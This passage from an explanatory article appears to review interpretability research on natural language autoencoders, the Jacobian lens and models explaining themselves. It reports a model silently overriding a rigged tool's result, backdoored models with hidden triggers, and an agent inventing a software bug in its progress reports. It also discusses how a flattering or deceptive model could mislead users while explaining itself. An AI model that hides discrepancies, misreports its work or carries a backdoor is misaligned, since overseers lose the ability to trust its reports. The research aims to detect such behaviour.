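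In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy or explaining why it hadn't used the tool's result. The descriptions suggested that it had already worked out the answer and used that instead, and the researchers confirmed this by tracing the model's steps.

### What rebuilding the activations tests

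Šekrst and Geld argue that successfully rebuilding activations from a description shows only that the description identifies them, not that it correctly says what they do. In their example, a pattern is active on words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately". A description might list these words and add that the model is deciding to soften bad news, or that it is estimating the reader's social class. If the words alone are enough to identify the pattern, rebuilding can't show which addition is true. To find out, researchers would have to change the pattern and see how the model's behaviour changed.

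Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting a true claim from a description worsened the rebuilt activations more, on average, than deleting a false one. But false claims related to the text also helped more than unrelated ones, as we would expect if a claim can often help by being close to the truth. For example, a description of a passage about Korean history might name a real historical source that the passage doesn't mention. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as rebuilding improved. All these claims were about the text, so researchers can check them against it. Claims about what the model was doing with the text are harder to check.

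A description can also score well by repeating the text. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested an autoencoder that took in activations from 12 consecutive positions and scored about 0.8. Its descriptions copied an average of 11.2 tokens (words or parts of words) in a row from the text. A program that received the last 12 tokens and no description scored 0.64. The paper's other tests suggest that copying isn't a major problem at present, but because it can raise scores, a high score is weak evidence of a good explanation.

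Researchers can get stronger evidence by editing a description. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse. They rebuilt the activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's own activations. The edit worked about half the time, and the line then usually ended in "mouse" or "house". Šekrst and Geld accept that such edits show the words refer to something that affects the model's output, but point out that they don't show whether it is a plan, a belief or something else.

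### What may get lost in words

A score between 0.6 and 0.8 leaves 20% to 40% of the variation in the activations unexplained. Some of it may be unimportant, and some may be hard to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention models that misbehave when a hidden trigger appears in a prompt. Such a model may be unable to describe its trigger, even though researchers can detect it by other methods.

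The way researchers keep the descriptions readable may also hide unfamiliar concepts. Before the main training, they teach the first copy to imitate summaries in which Claude guesses what a model would be processing at that point in the text. They then penalise it for moving too far from that style. In some early trials without this preparation, the descriptions became garbled while the rebuilding continued to improve. The finished descriptions do much better, since paraphrasing them or translating them into French hardly affects the score. But if the model uses a distinction that has no human name, the first copy will probably describe it with the nearest familiar phrase, and readers may think they understand it when they don't.

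The Jacobian lens loses other information. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related. The lens also has patterns only for single tokens, so "prompt injection", a way of attacking a model with hidden instructions, appears as two separate words. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes a method for reading out longer phrases.

Sometimes the lens's list makes no sense to anyone. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether such lists are noise, concepts without a single-word name, or something meaningful that they fail to recognise. The last possibility interests Pierucci and colleagues, who think the lens offers a concrete way to ask how much of a model's internal organisation can be put into words. However, people may still easily understand a representation that a model can't report. For example, linguists can describe Spanish grammar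 well, even if the part of Claude that produces it doesn't show up in the lens.

### The model as a teacher

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues propose "agentic interpretability", in which the model acts as a teacher and keeps track of what the user doesn't understand. This kind of help benefited the people who misread the credit-score displays, but the chatbot that gave it was explaining another system rather than itself.

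As Kim and colleagues acknowledge, this requires an honest teacher. A model that has learned to please people might give the explanation a user would like best. A deceptive model could use its information about the user to decide what to leave out. In either case, the user might enjoy the lesson and feel well informed.

Even an honest model could explain itself wrongly. Claude may not have been dishonest when it said it carried the 1 to add 36 and 59, since it probably had no better account to give. A model that was better at teaching could even make this kind of mistake harder to notice, because most users already believe that the sum involves carrying, and the false explanation fits that belief. Someone may still have to look inside the model to check the steps.

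Training might bring a model's actual reasons closer to the ones it states. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to reflect on principles such as honesty when interrupted during a task. They then tested it without interruptions, asking for progress reports in situations where an agent had invented a software bug. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When they removed the lens's patterns for words such as "ethical" and "truth", the score rose to 0.22. So training a model to state certain reasons can make related concepts affect what it does, even when nobody asks for its reasons.

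The study measured whether the reports were honest, not whether the model could accurately explain its own behaviour. Teaching a model to talk about itself can also make matters worse, as the experiment with weak and strong AI observers showed.
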